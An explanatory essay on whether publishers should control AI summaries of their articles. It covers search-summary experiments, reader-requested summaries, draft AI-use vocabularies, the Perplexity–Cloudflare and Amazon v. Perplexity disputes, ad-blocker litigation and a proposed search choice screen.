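Two randomised experiments from 2026 cast doubt on the claim that AI Overviews help people. Google could use that claim to argue that a publisher's refusal harms readers, even if they never asked for a summary. Wang, Gleason and colleagues state their findings in the title of their paper, *AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals Without Improving User Experience*. Liu puts the loss of clicks in the two experiments at about 40%.

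The other experiment, by Agarwal and Sen, ended with a survey about people's searches. They report in ProMarket that people who had seen AI Overviews didn't rate the quality of their searches any higher or find information any easier to get. AI Overviews at the very top of the page caused most of the lost clicks.

Radsch (2026) argues in *No Cure Without Evidence?* that this defeats Google's main defence. She works at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. Her title comes from Judge Mehta, who said in 2025 that he had omitted a publisher opt-out from his remedies partly because he had heard "no testimony from a single publisher".

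The experiments support her on referrals but are less decisive about readers. A survey at the end of two weeks could miss a small benefit, and the average effect could be zero because some people like the summaries and others find them annoying. Still, Google shows AI Overviews to nearly everyone, so the average matters. If the typical reader notices no improvement, it is hard to argue that readers' interests should override the *Gazette*'s refusal.

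These results don't tell us much about summaries that people request. Someone who presses a button has at least shown that she wants one.

### The reader's case

People have long skimmed newspapers, read them aloud and translated them for relatives without telling the publisher. To apply the *Gazette*'s refusal to a reader's "summarise" button, the browser would have to check the paper's conditions and then ignore the reader's command. If the publisher wanted proof, the browser would also have to report what the reader was doing, which is a lot of monitoring to stop one person from reading a shorter version of an article.

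A blanket refusal of AI also covers uses that the *Gazette* probably doesn't mind, such as a translation for a Polish reader or a plain-English version for someone with a learning disability.

A campaigner might ask a model to compare ten years of the *Gazette*'s reports about the pool and list the predictions that turned out to be wrong. If the newspaper could forbid this, it could make criticism much slower without openly objecting to it.

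Readers' freedom to choose their software also matters. Browsers already enlarge text, block pop-ups and remove clutter from pages, often against the wishes of the pages' designers. In a court case between Amazon and Perplexity, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued alongside the browser maker Mozilla and others that companies shouldn't have "veto power" over how people use public information on their websites. In its *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), EFF also warns that website owners would use such a power against competitors. This concern is plausible because Amazon has its own AI shopping assistant, Rufus.

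Publishers can answer that an AI company often controls "the reader's own tool." The company writes the software, picks the model and may process the article on its own servers. This weakens the privacy argument in particular, because a reader who avoids monitoring by the *Gazette* may be monitored by the AI company instead. By EFF's own account, when a user activates the assistant in Perplexity's browser, Comet, it may send Perplexity her instructions, information about the page and relevant browsing history.

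But this is a reason to regulate what AI companies do with people's reading, or to prefer models that run on the device, not a reason to let the *Gazette* decide whether she can have a summary.

Publishers can also point out that the Polish reader can't check the translation, but she would understand even less without it. A warning and a link to the original would help her more than a ban.

### The source's case

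An invented quotation harms the council leader and the *Gazette* regardless of who requested the summary. The amount of harm depends on how many people see the quotation and whether they can check it. A reader who presses "summarise" has the article in front of her and knows that software wrote the summary. Someone who sees an AI Overview may never open the article. Protecting the integrity of the work is therefore a good argument for giving publishers control over AI Overviews, but a poor one for giving them control over the reader's "summarise" button. If the reader posts the false quotation online as the *Gazette*'s reporting, the paper can object to the post.

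Payment follows a similar pattern. The newspaper has already sold the subscription or shown the ads when its reader presses the button, although she might scroll past fewer of them. It gets much less from an answer in search. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) examined an American panel's searches from 2025 and found that people clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, compared with 15% for pages without one. They clicked a source inside the AI Overview on about 1% of visits. The questions that trigger AI Overviews may need fewer clicks anyway, so the study doesn't show that the summaries caused the whole difference.

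The loss also varies between sites. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, compared English Wikipedia with its French and German editions, whose readers mostly didn't have AI Overviews yet, and found a much smaller loss than the experiments did. Wikipedia is among the sources that AI Overviews cite most often, so a local newspaper may lose more.

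Publishers' best argument for controlling the summaries readers request is scale. One person's summary costs the *Gazette* almost nothing, but a product that makes summaries for hundreds of millions of people could make local reporting unprofitable.

Readers can reply that an act doesn't become wrong because many people do it. European copyright law lets countries permit private copying if rights holders get fair compensation. Germany collects the money through levies on devices such as copiers and phones. A levy on AI subscriptions could likewise pay publishers without letting them veto what people do in private. But somebody would have to divide the money, and the *Gazette*'s share might be tiny. Britain would need a new law, because the High Court quashed its general exception for private copying in 2015.

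The argument from scale is much stronger when an AI company reuses a page it fetched for one customer to answer another, as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI do. Such a company is building a small collection of pages, whatever it calls the program that fetches them.

This suggests a reasonable rule for pasted addresses. An AI company could fetch an article despite the *Gazette*'s refusal if it used the copy only for the reader who asked and then deleted it. If it wanted to keep the copy for other customers, the refusal would apply. The rule shouldn't let a reader past a paywall without a subscription. The *Gazette* would still lose some advertising, and it would have to trust the company to delete the copy, but the reader would keep roughly the access she has in her browser.

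### A proposed exemption for private summaries

Silver (2025), in *Vocabulary For Expressing AI Substitutive Usage*, tried to separate private summaries from commercial ones in the IETF's vocabulary. Silver works for Advance, which owns Condé Nast, and submitted the proposal in September 2025, while publishers were objecting that the working group's draft had no category for AI answers.

The proposed category, "AI Substitutive Use", covers giving a work to a trained model when the output "incorporates, summarizes, aggregates or reproduces" it, including elements of its style. It excludes summaries that end users make directly from works they have lawfully acquired. Silver explains that this exemption doesn't apply to search, or to retrieving works online in summarised form. The *Gazette* could therefore refuse AI Overviews, answers from assistants and summaries of pages whose addresses readers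 paste in, but it couldn't refuse summaries made with the browser's button.

That is a sensible limit for a publisher to set, and it allows readers more than a blanket refusal would. The wording has several problems, though.

- The exemption mentions only summaries. A full translation arguably reproduces the article, so the Polish reader could use AI to shorten the pool story but not to translate it.
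- "Lawfully acquired" is clear enough for an e-book that somebody has bought. It is less clear for an article that a subscriber has emailed to a friend.
- The end user must make the summary "directly", and the draft contrasts her with "a search application or bot". Comet's assistant acts on her instructions but can also click through pages by itself, so it could belong on either side.
- Despite its name, the category doesn't depend on whether the output replaces the original. A single sentence that persuades someone to open the article could count just as much as a complete retelling.

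A test based on whether an AI answer substitutes for the original would fit publishers' complaint better, but it would be hard to apply. An AI company would have to predict whether its answer will satisfy a reader before writing it. The company can much more easily check whether it is about to summarise something.

The proposal never became part of the vocabulary. Silver designed it to fit inside the catch-all category the editors later dropped, and the draft expired in March 2026. But Keller and Thomson's version 08 has a similar exemption for works the user provides directly. Unlike Silver's, it covers every kind of output, so the Polish reader could paste in the text and have it translated.

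### When can a company set a preference aside?

Version 08 of the vocabulary leaves the decision to follow a source's preference almost entirely to the company. According to Keller and Thomson, anyone who receives a preference "has a choice", and the vocabulary doesn't cover which purposes might justify ignoring it. Drafts from 2025 gave examples of such purposes, including free expression, research and accessibility.

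Removing the examples avoids an argument about what belongs on the list. But the text then gives no more support to a company that ignores a refusal in order to help a blind reader than to one that ignores it to make money. The examples wouldn't have been binding, but the makers of accessibility tools could have cited them.

The draft does mention accessibility in its Search category, but that doesn't help an assistant that reads out a whole article.

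Disabled readers have firmer protection in law, and version 08 states that preferences don't affect exceptions to copyright. In Britain, a disabled person with lawful access to a work may make an accessible copy for personal use, or have someone make it for them, and a contract can't take this right away. The Marrakesh Treaty of 2013 requires its members to allow accessible copies for people who are blind or otherwise have difficulty reading print. The *Gazette*'s `ai-use=n` can't override these protections.

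They don't protect the Polish reader, who isn't disabled. She needs the article in another form for much the same practical reason as the blind reader, but she has to rely on the paper's goodwill or a more general exception. Publishers could solve this by permitting private translation in their terms, and would probably lose very few sales.

### Perplexity and Cloudflare

Cloudflare set up new sites that disallowed all bots and blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, then asked Perplexity about the sites and received detailed answers. In August 2025, based on this test, it accused Perplexity of switching to an undeclared program that posed as an ordinary Chrome browser. It also removed the company from its list of verified bots.

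Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had confused an assistant with a crawler. It said its assistant fetches a page to answer a person's question and doesn't store the page for training. It also said that much of the disputed traffic belonged to BrowserBase, an outside service it used only occasionally. The companies argued in blog posts rather than in court.

Cloudflare's test partly supports each side. Its staff asked the questions that triggered the visits, so every visit could have been a response to a user, and the test doesn't show that Perplexity was collecting those sites in bulk. But it is good evidence that blocking the declared bots wasn't enough to keep Perplexity out, and a user's request doesn't explain why a company should disguise its fetcher as Chrome.

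A company that fetches pages from its own servers should identify itself, because a publisher can't set terms for a visitor it can't recognise. This holds even though identification makes the company's assistant easy to block, as happened with Perplexity's declared bots. Someone using a translation tool inside her browser shouldn't have to identify herself.

Cloudflare held up ChatGPT as a better example because its fetcher stopped when robots.txt told it to, which OpenAI no longer promises.

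### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon sued Perplexity over its Comet browser, whose assistant can shop on Amazon through a user's logged-in account. In March 2026, a district court in California ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon accounts. On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, lifted the order.

The case turned on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law from 1986 that applies to people who access a computer without authorisation. Somebody therefore had to decide who was accessing Amazon's computers. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains how Comet works:

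1. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions, such as what to click next.

The Ninth Circuit concluded that Perplexity's assistant is "a tool, not a person", and that the user is the one who accesses Amazon with its help. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary people criminals for using an AI agent (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

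Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September and left the ruling in place (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case has gone back to the district court, so Amazon can still win on other grounds.

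This helps readers who want to summarise an open article, since their own browser has also fetched the page. But the judges stressed that they were interpreting one law on the facts before them and weren't setting up "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They didn't decide whether an AI summary infringes copyright. The reasoning is much less helpful to an assistant that fetches a pasted web address, because then the AI company's server contacts the publisher's.

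Courts have disagreed about remote recording services, which raise a similar question. In 2008, an American appeals court held that customers of the cable company Cablevision made the copies themselves when they pressed "record" on a recorder at the company's premises. In 2017, the EU's top court ruled that VCAST, an online service that recorded Italian television for its customers, couldn't rely on the exception for private copying because it also supplied access to the programmes. An assistant that fetches articles for its users looks more like VCAST than a browser does.

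The Ninth Circuit noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. The *Gazette* could likewise forbid its subscribers to use AI agents. That would be an unattractive way to protect its income, because it would have to enforce the rule against its own customers, probably by cancelling their subscriptions.

Eric Goldman, a law professor who comments on the ruling alongside McCarthy, sees problems on both sides. If websites put up more barriers of this kind, people going about their day could break rules they have never read. But Amazon made its wishes clear, and a website needs some way to keep out hostile visitors. Goldman doubts there is an easy answer. A rule that treats on-device tools and company servers differently would at least deal with the cases where the reader's claim is strongest.

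### Axel Springer and the ad blocker

The German publisher Axel Springer has spent years trying to stop readers' software from altering its pages. Its opponent is Eyeo, which makes Adblock Plus, a browser extension that hides ads.

Axel Springer first argued that ad blocking was unfair competition. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected this argument in April 2018, partly because readers decide whether to install an ad blocker. Publishers can respond by turning away readers who use one.

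The publisher then argued under copyright law that the code of its websites is a computer program, and that Adblock Plus changes this program without permission when it alters the page in a reader's browser. Two courts in Hamburg dismissed the claim, in 2022 and 2023. On 31 July 2025, the Federal Court of Justice partly overturned the second decision and sent the case back, without ruling that ad blocking is illegal. It found that the Hamburg court hadn't properly established which parts of the code copyright protects and whether the extension alters them.

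An October 2024 decision of the EU's top court favours Eyeo. In that case, software for cheating at a PlayStation game changed some of the values the game kept in memory but left its code alone. The court held that this didn't infringe the copyright in the program. The German judges thought an ad blocker might still be different, depending on how it affects the code the browser creates from a web page.

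If Axel Springer eventually wins, the ruling could affect far more than advertising. A translation tool that replaces the text of the pool story also alters the page, as does an extension that increases the contrast for someone with poor eyesight. A summary in a separate panel might be safe, because it can leave the page unchanged. The law would then favour the AI summary the *Gazette* fears over the accessibility tool it doesn't mind. That is a good reason not to base what readers may do with a page on how their software changes its code.

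### What can readers choose?

Readers have little control over summaries they didn't ask for. Since May 2024, Google has offered a "Web" filter that shows only links, but readers have to select it for each search. In their settings, DuckDuckGo and Brave let people switch off AI answers, and Apple lets them switch off notification summaries.

A permanent off switch in Google Search could do more for publishers than their own opt-out, because it would remove the whole AI Overview and give every site on the page a better chance of a click. Agarwal and Sen's experiment suggests that the gain could be large, but its participants didn't choose to lose their summaries, and people who do choose to might behave differently. Few people change default settings, so Google would probably have to ask them directly for the switch to have much effect on traffic.

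Choosing sources is harder still. Google's "Preferred Sources" feature, introduced in August 2025, lets people pick outlets they want to see more often in Top Stories. Adding the *Gazette* can make its links more prominent there, but doesn't ensure that an AI answer uses its account of the council meeting. A reader can ask an assistant to use only the *Gazette*, but the assistant may not be able to, and a paper that has refused AI use may not want it to.

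British readers may soon have more choice of search service. In September 2026, the CMA proposed that Google show Android and Chrome users a list of up to twelve search services, which could include AI assistants for the first time (Rijo (2026), in *CMA would put AI assistants on a 12-slot Google choice screen*). Users would try their choice for at least a week before Google asked them to confirm it, and would get a reminder about once a year. The CMA expected to make a final decision before the end of 2026.

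To qualify for the list, a service would have to attribute publishers' work clearly. This could give the CMA some influence over how companies other than Google credit the *Gazette*. A company that didn't want its assistant on the list could ignore the condition, but being listed could put the assistant in front of millions of people.
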